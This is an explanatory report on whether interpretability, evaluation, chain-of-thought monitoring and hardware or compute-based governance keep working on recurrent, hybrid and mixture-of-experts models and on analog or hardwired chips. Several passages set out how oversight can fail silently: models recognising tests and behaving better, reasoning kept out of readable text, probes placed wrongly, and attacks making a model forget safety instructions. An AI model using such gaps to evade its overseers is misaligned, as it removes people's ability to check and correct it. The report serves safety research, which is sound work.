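# Would AI safety tools survive a change in model architecture or computing hardware?

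## What today's safety tools assume about models and chips

AI safety tools are the methods people use to understand, test and regulate AI models. Almost all of them were developed around one design of language model, the transformer, and one family of digital chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Both could be replaced, because engineers already build language models without attention, the transformer's central operation, and chips that store a model's numbers as electrical properties of a material. Whether a safety tool would keep working after such a change depends on which properties of the model and chip it relies on.

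### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model holds a vector for each token, typically a row of several thousand numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens enters the model as ten vectors. These pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them a little using the model's weights, which are numbers the model learned in training and are the same for every input. The numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input are its activations.

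Each layer begins with attention. For every position in the text, the model computes a score against each earlier position, converts the scores into shares that add up to one (softmax), and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their shares. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internals of models, describes attention as mainly moving information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information or supplying remembered facts. Given the words "The capital of France is", for example, attention can move information about "capital" and "France" to the last position, while MLPs add what the model has learned about the pair.

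Neither part overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its result to them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors as they leave layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can take it apart again and ask what each component put in, and Barez and colleagues give this as one reason why transformers lend themselves to study.

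After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token on the list. Software picks one token (here, most likely "Paris"), adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Developers also train models to write out their working before they answer, which they also do token by token, as text that anyone with access can read.

### Why GPUs suit the work

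Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Multiplying the vectors of $B$ tokens, each $D$ numbers long, by a weight matrix with $F$ columns takes about $2BDF$ operations, because each of the $BF$ results needs $D$ multiplications and almost as many additions. None of these results depends on another, so GPUs can compute many of them in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100 GPU contains 108 processors, with special circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply small blocks of a matrix at a time. Its successor, the H100, can perform nearly $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations per second.

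The difficult part is moving the weights to the processors from separate memory. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a matrix multiplication on an H100 has to process about 300 tokens at once before the chip spends longer calculating than waiting for data. Much of the interest in other kinds of chip comes from this problem. For example, Manea's *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) discusses computing inside the memory itself to avoid moving attention data back and forth.

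Digital chips have two further properties that safety work relies on. First, they can copy a model exactly, so a developer can run the same model in a thousand places. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that each text generation in a deployed system uses its own copy of the model, possibly on separate machines. Second, their computation can be counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a multiplication or addition of the kind just described. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would keep one H100 busy for about 3,200 years at full speed, or 10,000 of them for about four months. Training on that scale leaves traces in purchase orders and power bills.

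### Four kinds of tool

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations and weights. For example, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found a direction in the residual stream that they could use to push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations is called steering. A simpler method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect something, such as deception, from the activations alone.

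Evaluation judges a model by its outputs, without examining its internals. A tester might send a model several hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it fulfils. Chain-of-thought monitoring also works from outputs. A person or a second model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, and looks for bad intentions or errors.

Chip-level governance would rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips or servers that let others verify or limit how their owners use them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chips regularly attest to their compliance by sending a report that a licensing authority can verify. More forceful designs include slowing chips down, the subject of *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which also cites earlier plans for offline licensing and for off-switches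 inside the chip.

A compute threshold is a legal limit on training computation above which a developer must, for instance, report the model to a regulator and test it for dangerous capabilities. Thresholds are attractive because training computation roughly tracks capability and developers can estimate it before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them as a filter that triggers a closer look, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires.

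### What the tools take for granted

Interpretability researchers need to read activations at known places in a model. In a transformer, those places are the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLPs. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the field developed many of its defining techniques specifically for these components. A recurrent model stores what it has read in a fixed-size state and may have no equivalent places.

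Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model writes out its reasoning as text. Models are not mathematically required to do this. A model could reason in its activations and output only the answer, which would leave no reasoning for a monitor to read.

Many methods also assume that a model produces its output one token at a time. Researchers often measure behaviour by the next token, such as whether the reply to a malicious request begins with "yes" or "no". Barez and colleagues point out that this fits badly with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions together and refine them over several rounds. Most methods for tracing the chain of components behind an output have the same limit, because they explain the choice of one specific token.

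A test result applies to a particular set of weights and remains useful only if those weights stay fixed. If a model keeps learning after release, the evaluation applies to an earlier version. Barez and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change even when the measured behaviour looks the same.

Safety testing and interpretability research both rely on exact copies and repeatable runs. Testers examine one copy of a model and draw conclusions about all the others. Interpretability researchers run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute the difference in output to that change. Digital chips can provide exact copies and repeatable runs if engineers take some care over the order of the arithmetic. Analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as current, are worse at this. *Analog-memory-based 14nm Hardware Accelerator for Dense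 Deep Neural Networks including Transformers* describes one such chip but says digital arithmetic is much better for work that requires "true reproducibility".

Regulators usually set compute thresholds in integer or floating-point operations, so a threshold works only if somebody can count the work in digital operations. It also helps if powerful chips are few and traceable, because a regulator can then compare a developer's reported total with the machines the developer owns. Chip-level governance depends much more on chips being few and traceable. A mechanism built into new chips doesn't cover old ones, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would lie outside any such scheme during the transition.

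In the table below, "partly" means that some methods of that kind depend on the assumption and others do not.

| Assumption | Interpretability | Evaluation | Chip-level governance | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations can be read at known places | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasoning is written as text | No | Partly: chain-of-thought monitoring | No | No |
| Output comes one token at a time | Partly: methods that explain a single token | Partly: tests that score the next token | No | No |
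| Weights are fixed between test and use | Yes | Yes | Partly: rules tied to one identified model | Partly: the count needs an end to training |
| Weights can be copied exactly and runs repeated | Yes | Yes | Partly: checks that re-run a computation | No |
| Work can be counted in digital operations | No | No | Partly: limits on a chip's speed | Yes |
| Powerful chips are few and traceable | No | No | Yes | Partly: checks on what developers report |

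Compute thresholds rely on fixed weights because a developer can total the operations only once training has stopped, and a model that keeps learning while in use has no clear end to its training. Chip-level governance relies on fixed weights because some proposals tie permission to a particular model, and a model that kept changing would be harder to recognise. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, for example, proposes binding the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying. Some proposed checks rely on exact repetition because they re-run a sample of a reported computation on a trusted machine and compare the results.

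The only assumption that all four kinds of tool share, at least in part, is that the model's weights are fixed. Grading finished answers is the simplest method and assumes the least. The grader needs the answers and good reason to think that the tested model is the one people will use.

### Architecture and hardware

"A different kind of AI" can mean a model with a different architecture or one that runs on different hardware. An architecture is the mathematics of a model, meaning which operations it applies to its inputs and weights, and in what order. Hardware is the physical machinery that carries out those operations. For example, attention is part of a model's architecture, but whether a weight is stored as sixteen digital bits or as the conductance of a tiny device depends on the hardware.

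A model's architecture and the hardware it runs on can each change without the other. Taalas, a Toronto startup that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, makes chips that are each built for one model. The first, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary transformer from Meta that people normally run on GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes a chip that casts a model's weights and the flow of its data into transistors, so the HC1 does not fetch the weights from memory. The model's architecture is unchanged, but the hardware is very different from a general-purpose GPU.

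Even this change, which leaves the mathematics alone, weakens some of the assumptions. To fit the model onto the chip, Taalas stored its weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that this version loses some quality compared with the GPU version. So a safety test of Llama on a GPU tests a slightly different model from the one on the chip. Bajic also reports that a team of 24 brought out this first product for $30 million. The HC1 runs one small model and cannot train a new one, so it can't replace a cluster of GPUs, but it suggests that specialised chips for running models could come from smaller firms as well as a few giant ones. Mackin and Rasch's *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference* describes a more radical change, an analog chip that stores a transformer's weights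 as conductances and reads them with some noise every time.

More often, the architecture changes and the hardware stays the same. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that recurrent and convolutional networks also consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a developer can replace attention with a recurrent operation and keep the same GPUs. A regulator's count of operations would still work, as would a licence check in the chip. Interpretability researchers would have to look for another part of the model to read.

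New hardware can lead designers to change a model's architecture slightly. For example, softmax is hard to build in analog circuits because it has to add up values across all the tokens, and Manea describes designers who replace it with something simpler.

### Survives, survives after adaptation, fails

A tool *survives* a change if people can use it unaltered on the new model or chip, with the same procedure and about the same reliability. It *survives after adaptation* if people have to alter it and someone has shown that the altered version works. Retraining a probe at a new place in the model and amending the definition in a law both count as adaptation. A tool *fails* if it no longer does its job and nobody has shown a working repair.

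Each verdict covers one tool and one change, since the same law may survive a new architecture but fail on a new chip. A tool survives if it works as well after the change as it did on transformers and GPUs, where it was already imperfect. Barez and colleagues note that steering can lose much of its effect on unfamiliar inputs, and that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. If steering is equally unreliable on a recurrent model, it still counts as surviving the change.

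A safety tool can also fail without visibly breaking. A probe placed in the wrong part of a model will still produce a score, and a developer who trained a model on analog chips could truthfully report very few floating-point operations. Such failures are more dangerous than visible ones because the people relying on the result get no warning.

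## Interpretability methods tried on recurrent models

Recurrent language models have little or no attention, but they run on the same GPUs as transformers and also generate text one token at a time. Because so little else changes, they are a good test of which interpretability methods depend on attention, and researchers have been using them this way since 2024. Methods that read or alter the residual stream have mostly worked, but methods that trace how information moves from word to word have had to be rebuilt, and they sometimes reveal a different mechanism from the one in transformers.

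### How a recurrent model remembers

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store vectors for every token it has read. A recurrent model reads the text in order and updates a state at each token. The state is a set of numbers that takes up the same amount of memory however long the text is.

Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step needed the result of the one before. Newer ones use a simpler update that GPUs can compute for many steps in parallel. The best known are Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, and RWKV, which Bo Peng and colleagues introduced the same year. Mamba is a state space model, which means it updates its state with learned linear equations. Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers.

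Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out the update for one channel of a Mamba layer. Leaving out a term that passes the current input straight through, it is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$ (a single number), $h_t$ is the state (a short list of numbers) and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ controls how the new input enters, and $C_t$ controls what the channel reads out. Mamba computes all three partly from the current token, so one token can change the state a lot while another barely changes it.

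Starting from an empty state, three tokens give

$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3,$$

and the output at the third token is therefore

$$y_3 = (C_3A_3A_2B_1)\,x_1 + (C_3A_3B_2)\,x_2 + (C_3B_3)\,x_3.$$

Each bracket is a single number, the weight that the third position gives to the first, second or third. Attention also produces a weighted sum over positions, so a recurrent layer implies something like an attention pattern even though it never compares two tokens directly. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) describes the sum as an associative memory. Each earlier token stores a value under a key, $B$, and the current token retrieves the values whose keys match its query, $C$.

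The $A$ terms make the pattern unusual. Suppose the state is a single number, every $B$ and $C$ equals 1, and $A$ is 0.9 at each step. The three weights are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so older tokens fade gradually. If the third token sets $A_3$ to 0.1 instead, the weights become 0.09, 0.1 and 1, and the model retains almost nothing from before that token.

### What happens to methods that inspect attention heads

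A transformer computes its attention weights explicitly, so a researcher can look up how much weight a given head gave the 17th token, or block the head from using that token and see what changes. A recurrent model never explicitly computes the weights in the brackets above, so the researcher has to reconstruct them. These weights are harder to interpret than attention weights because they can be negative and need not add up to one. There are also far more of them, since every channel in a layer has its own $A$.

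Even a complete reconstruction would omit one of the two ways Mamba layers move information between tokens. Before the state update, a short convolution blends each token with the few before it.

The fixed size of the state causes a different problem. A transformer keeps the 17th token's vectors separate from all the others, but a recurrent model adds every token's contribution to the same fixed set of numbers, so researchers have no separate entry for the 17th token to inspect. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, call the state of modern state space models an "opaque learned summary of the past". They build alternatives whose memory people can read directly, because each number in the state describes the recent past in a known mathematical form. On a copying task, they plotted how much weight the memory gave to each past moment and found that the weight fell on the items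 the model had to copy. So far they have demonstrated this only on synthetic tasks.

Mamba keeps the transformer's residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this stream, which a researcher can read at any layer and any token.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) carried out the first systematic test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They took three methods that work on transformers, all of which use the residual stream, and repeated the published experiments on Mamba and RWKV.

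For steering, they used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer, multiplied this vector by a number between about −3 and 3, and added it to the model's activations while it answered new questions. They did this for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a survival instinct.

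The cleanest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer of about the same size pretrained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Among larger models, RWKV with 7 billion parameters responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, though its responses varied less from layer to layer. The same steering procedure therefore works on these recurrent models, but it had only a weak effect on refusal.

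Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors from the compressed state itself. These worked too, although combining them with ordinary steering vectors added only slightly to the effect. State steering was particularly convenient for generating text, because a single change to the state just before the reply carries forward, while ordinary steering adds a vector at every token. After one such change, with a vector for "use French" rather than English, RWKV answered in French when asked for a story about dogs.

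The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Researchers train a small linear map for each layer that converts the residual stream into a guess at the final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the guesses improved steadily with depth and were better than those from a simpler method with no trained map. Guesses from Mamba's early layers were worse than those from a transformer's, probably because Mamba uses the same table of vectors for input and output tokens. With a shared table, early guesses tend to show the current input token. This effect doesn't depend on recurrence and would also occur in a transformer with a shared table.

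The experiment closest to a safety application dealt with knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard Bob questions, where the model's own answer was misleading. They also built an anomaly detector to flag inputs whose probe readings were unlike those from the easy Alice questions.

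The table gives the average scores for four of the probing methods. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Probe, Mamba | Probe, transformer | Anomaly detector, Mamba | Anomaly detector, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
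| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On average, the probes did slightly better on Mamba than on the transformer, and the anomaly detector did slightly worse, but results varied widely by task. Logistic regression scored 0.97 on Mamba for a sentiment task but only about 0.5 for two of the arithmetic tasks, where it was also close to guessing on the transformer. Because the probes were already this unreliable on the transformer, they survive the change of architecture.

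It makes sense that these methods transferred. Probes and lenses require a vector at a known place that summarises what the model has computed so far, whether attention or a recurrent state put the information there.

### Steering the recurrence itself

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, designed a steering method based on Mamba's internal mechanisms. They were trying to improve performance, so their results are not direct evidence about refusal or honesty.

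The researchers first looked for a layer that forces varied information through a narrow set of parameters. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, they measured how widely each layer spreads its work and found a sharp peak at layer 20. Of that layer's 768 directions, they selected 668 that varied strongly with the recurrent updates. They set each of these to zero in turn and recorded how much the model's next-token accuracy fell. Finally, they multiplied the 435 most important directions by five and another 155 by two, and left the rest unchanged.

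Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for any of the benchmarks. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, Mamba's score rose from 84% to 92%.

One reason for caution is that two of the seven models are modified versions of Mamba that the team made itself. Another is that the intervention amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 directions, so it is hardly narrow. The results for IFEval, a test of instruction following, also conflict. The text reports a 17.5% improvement on IFEval, the largest on any benchmark, but in the experiment comparing steering targets, Mamba scores 72.5% both with and without steering. In that experiment, choosing the right layer only avoided the damage that steering other layers caused.

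The work shows that researchers can use the reconstructed attention weights to help search for a place to intervene inside the recurrence, but it's weaker evidence that the search is reliable.

### Tracing circuits

Paulo and colleagues didn't try to find circuits, which is much harder than training a probe. A circuit is the set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for one with activation patching, in which they copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt and check whether the answer changes. In a transformer, they often patch attention heads one at a time.

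Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters completes short stories in which three friends go somewhere together and two of them give something to the third. The model had to supply the third friend's name. If the friends are Isaac, Lauren and Lucas, and Isaac and Lauren give away a necklace, the right answer is Lucas. Researchers had already worked out how a small transformer does this, largely in terms of attention heads. Mamba has no heads, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the state, the parts of the convolution, and the inputs to whole layers.

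Most of the evidence pointed to layer 39 of 48. The researchers searched for the smallest set of layers that had to pass information between tokens for the model to succeed, and layer 39 was in every set they found. When they subtracted the average activation for one name at that layer and added the average for another, the model switched its answer to the new name more than 95% of the time.

A transferred tool could go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, the convolution in layer 39 moves each name forward by one token before it enters the state, so a researcher looking for "Lucas" in the state's input would have to check the token after "Lucas" rather than "Lucas" itself.

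Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted two automated tools for finding circuits. The resulting circuit used only some of the connections between layers and still got 88% of held-out examples right. But the tools don't show what each part does, and the researchers did not determine what happens before layer 39 or how later layers turn that layer's output into an answer.

*Towards Universality* (2024) studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. By patching states in Mamba, the study traced induction mostly to the state in layer 17, with a weaker contribution from layer 20. In transformers, particular attention heads are well known to perform induction.

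Circuit analysis thus still works once adapted, at least for small models and simple tasks. But the map of an existing circuit doesn't carry over, so someone who knows which attention heads complete a sentence in a transformer has to search again in Mamba.

### Hybrids divide the work

Hybrid models let researchers compare attention and recurrence inside the same network. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) makes this comparison for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given several countries paired with their capitals, a model will supply the capital of the next country.

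In transformers, certain attention heads produce a function vector, an activation that represents the task. Researchers can take a head's average output over prompts that contain examples and add it to a prompt that contains none. If the model then does the task better, the vector represented the task. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but searched for the heads in only six: two transformers, Mamba, its successor Mamba2, and two hybrids. They treated the output of each state space component as a head.

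All the models learned from examples in broadly similar ways, but their internals differed. Adding function vectors helped the transformers and the original Mamba on tasks that drew on stored knowledge, such as naming capital cities, but did little for Mamba2. Removing the output of Mamba2's heads still hurt performance about as much as it did in other models, so Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba2 learns from examples by some other mechanism. They suggest that each of its heads may be too small to represent a whole task.

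In both hybrids, the function vectors that mattered were mainly in the attention layers. Zamba2, one of the hybrids, has only 6 attention layers to 37 Mamba2 layers, yet steering the attention layers helped much more than steering the Mamba2 layers. On tasks that required understanding a passage, steering the recurrent parts of either hybrid made performance worse. The search for heads used only 25 prompts and one random seed, and function vectors explained little about the passage tasks in any model.

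Kale and colleagues traced information through hybrids more closely. They gave models stories containing facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden". To say where the ball is, a model has to identify Alice as the owner and then look up her location. They copied the activation at the last token of one story into another story where Alice was somewhere else, and recorded which place the model now favoured. They did this at every layer of twelve models, including both transformers and hybrids.

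In every model, the step from "Alice" to a place happened in an attention layer. In NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron-H, 28 of the 52 layers move information between tokens. Only 4 of those 28 use attention, but they accounted for 95% of this step. Eight attention heads in one layer reproduced nearly the whole effect. The recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to the attention layer that used it.

Safety researchers who study only a hybrid's few attention layers could miss information in its recurrent layers that affects its answers. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with the memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the new location, relative to the original one, by 2.7 on average, and it raised them in all 200 stories. Swapping two places that the question didn't concern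 had almost no effect.

The recurrent layers could therefore look up a fact without further help from attention. The change was usually too small to alter the model's first choice, and it appeared in only four of the seven hybrids tested. It was hard to predict from the architecture which models would show the effect. One NVIDIA model did, although the larger model NVIDIA distilled it from did not. An inspector who examined only the attention heads would find most of the retrieval in these models but miss a second route in some of them.

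### Do recurrent models learn the same features?

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which should be active at any moment. A feature might respond to legal language or to the names of cities. If recurrent models and transformers learn mostly the same features, some of what researchers know about one could apply to the other.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia, a 70-million-parameter transformer. They ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each sparse autoencoder feature in a middle layer was active. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of tokens where both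 were active divided by the number where at least one was. They classed 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned and concluded that methods developed for transformers, including circuit analysis, are "likely transferable to SSMs with high fidelity".

The headline figure is much less impressive than it sounds. An overlap of 1 would mean that two features were active on exactly the same tokens, but the study's best match scored 0.412. The team counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold chosen after seeing the scores, and had no random baseline. A baseline matters because chance overlap depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features would overlap by about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, but by 0.35 if each were active on 52%.

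The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia's larger dictionary could inflate the alignment by offering more candidates for every match, and that Mamba's smaller one could force unrelated things to share a feature. They found a Mamba feature that responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a timestamp. They attribute this difference to Mamba's limited memory, but the smaller dictionary could also have caused it.

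*Towards Universality* provides some independent support for their general conclusion. It found broadly similar features in Mamba and Pythia using a different measure, based on correlation.

The survey by Barez and colleagues, published two months later, is more reserved. It reports that researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to recurrent models "with varying success". It also lists basic open questions, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace cause and effect through a series of state updates.

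These two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because one mostly concerns which concepts a model represents and the other mostly concerns how the model moves information between tokens. Mamba and Pythia both learn to predict text and both have a residual stream, so they may well represent many of the same concepts there. A method that only reads those concepts could work on either model. But two models could have identical features for "Alice" and "garden" while one connects them through an attention head and the other through a recurrent state.

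Nagaraj and colleagues go too far in extending their conclusion to circuit analysis, because they compared which features were active and never traced how information moved. The results on Mamba2 and the hybrids suggest that information takes different routes in different models, even when the models behave alike.

Finding the concepts a model represents is easier than tracing the routes by which it computes and uses them, and it is still valuable for safety work. Researchers can build a probe for deception once they have found how the model represents that concept. Showing that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users would also require knowing the routes, and researchers have traced only a few of these in recurrent models.

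### A monitor for forgetting

Recurrent models also allow a kind of monitoring that has no direct equivalent in a transformer. Everything the model remembers passes through the matrix $A_t$ at each step, so the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, limits how long a memory can last. In Mamba the matrix is diagonal, so the spectral radius is the largest number on the diagonal, which is easy to compute.

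If the spectral radius stayed at 0.98, at most about 13% of a token's original contribution would remain after 100 more tokens. At 0.5, at most 0.1% would remain after ten. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports that trained models usually operate between 0.95 and 0.99. Accuracy on test tasks fell from above 80% to below 30% as the radius dropped past roughly 0.90.

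SpectralGuard, Bonetto's monitor, tracks this number in every layer while the model runs and raises an alarm when the number falls too low. It is meant to catch inputs that make a model lose its memory while its answers still look normal. Such an input could, for example, make a model forget a safety instruction from the start of a long conversation. The monitor adds less than 15 milliseconds per token. On a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.961 against ordinary attacks and 0.842 against attackers who had adapted to it. Bonetto tested Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and also applied the monitor to Zamba2.

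A low spectral radius is a more reliable sign of memory loss than a high one is of intact memory. The measure takes only the largest number on the diagonal, so one slowly fading part of the state could keep it high after the rest had gone. Bonetto's theoretical limit allowed memories to last more than a million tokens, but in practice they lasted a thousand at most. The monitor also doesn't show what the model remembers or how it uses that information, so it would complement probes but could not replace them.

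### Few tests on large models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The circuit study by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a model with 370 million parameters, and the largest recurrent model that Paulo and colleagues tested had 7 billion. Kale and colleagues tested the largest model, a 47-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H. It was one of the hybrids whose later recurrent layers showed no sign of looking up facts, so findings from smaller models in a family may not hold for larger ones.

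It is unclear how many of the largest models in use in late 2026 are hybrids. Among openly available models, Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H are hybrids, and Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, probably is. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, covering both ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. If Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, researchers already have sparse autoencoders for a recurrent design that people use. That doesn't establish that a safety tool based on them would work as well as it does on a transformer.

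The Alice and Bob experiment, in which probes recovered correct answers that the model did not give, would come closest to settling this if it were repeated on hybrids. Paulo and colleagues left hybrids out because hybrids have attention layers and so did not fit the team's definition of a recurrent model. Later studies of hybrids by Wang and colleagues and by Kale and colleagues examined how models learn from examples and look up facts, but did not repeat the test.

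## Sparse models, in which only part of the network runs

A sparse model leaves much of its network unused, and there are two main kinds. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token, and the rest stay idle. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are permanently zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Developers adopted mixture of experts because it makes large models cheaper to run. Weight-sparse models are far more expensive to run, but researchers built them because they hoped to understand them.

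### How a router picks experts

A mixture-of-experts transformer keeps its attention layers and its residual stream, but replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones. The router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$ for the current token's vector $x$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set written $T$ here, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}.$$

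Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs two of them. It runs the first two and gives their outputs weights of 0.73 and 0.27. (Some models compute these shares over all the experts, including the idle ones.)

Choosing 2 experts from 4 allows six combinations. Choosing 8 from 256 allows

$$\binom{256}{8} = \frac{256!}{8!\;248!} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14},$$

or about 410 trillion. Each layer makes its own choice, so the numbers multiply. With 50 such layers, the number of possible routes for a single token has 731 digits.

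A model will only ever use a tiny fraction of these routes, and a researcher studying one prompt can record which experts ran. But a small change in wording can send a token to different experts, so a circuit found on one sentence may not run at all on a similar one. Activation patching also becomes harder to interpret, because changing one activation can push one expert's score above another's, which switches a whole sub-network on or off. The researcher has to decide whether to allow that or hold the routing fixed.

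### An architectural change that has already happened

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls mixture of experts the "dominant choice" for scaling up language models. Openly available examples include DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 128 experts in each layer and runs about 6% of them for each token.

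Most safety tools needed no change. People who grade a model's answers or read its written reasoning work with the same kind of text as before. Methods that use the residual stream also still work, because experts add their outputs to it as an ordinary MLP does. Developers can still count training operations for legal limits, although they now base the count on only the parameters active for each token.

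Methods for studying the inside of the MLP needed adapting. A neuron inside an expert has an activation only when the router chooses that expert, so researchers have to collect separate data for every expert. They also need a way to explain the router, which dense models don't have because every token passes through the same MLP.

### Are experts easier to understand?

Researchers had hoped that experts would specialise, so that people could identify a model's functions from a list of its parts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found some support for this in toy networks trained on artificial data, but left open whether large language models behave the same way.

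Herbst and colleagues tested 12 language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code, using between 1 and 64 neurons per probe. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron comes close to representing a single concept. One neuron was often nearly enough in a mixture-of-experts model, while probes on dense models usually needed more. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also tended to do better.

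This comparison may overstate how well the experts performed. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a model with hundreds of experts many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens showed the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would score 0.95 out of 1 on their measure.

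They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where that expert contributed most. A second language model used each label to judge which new passages had activated that expert, and most labels scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

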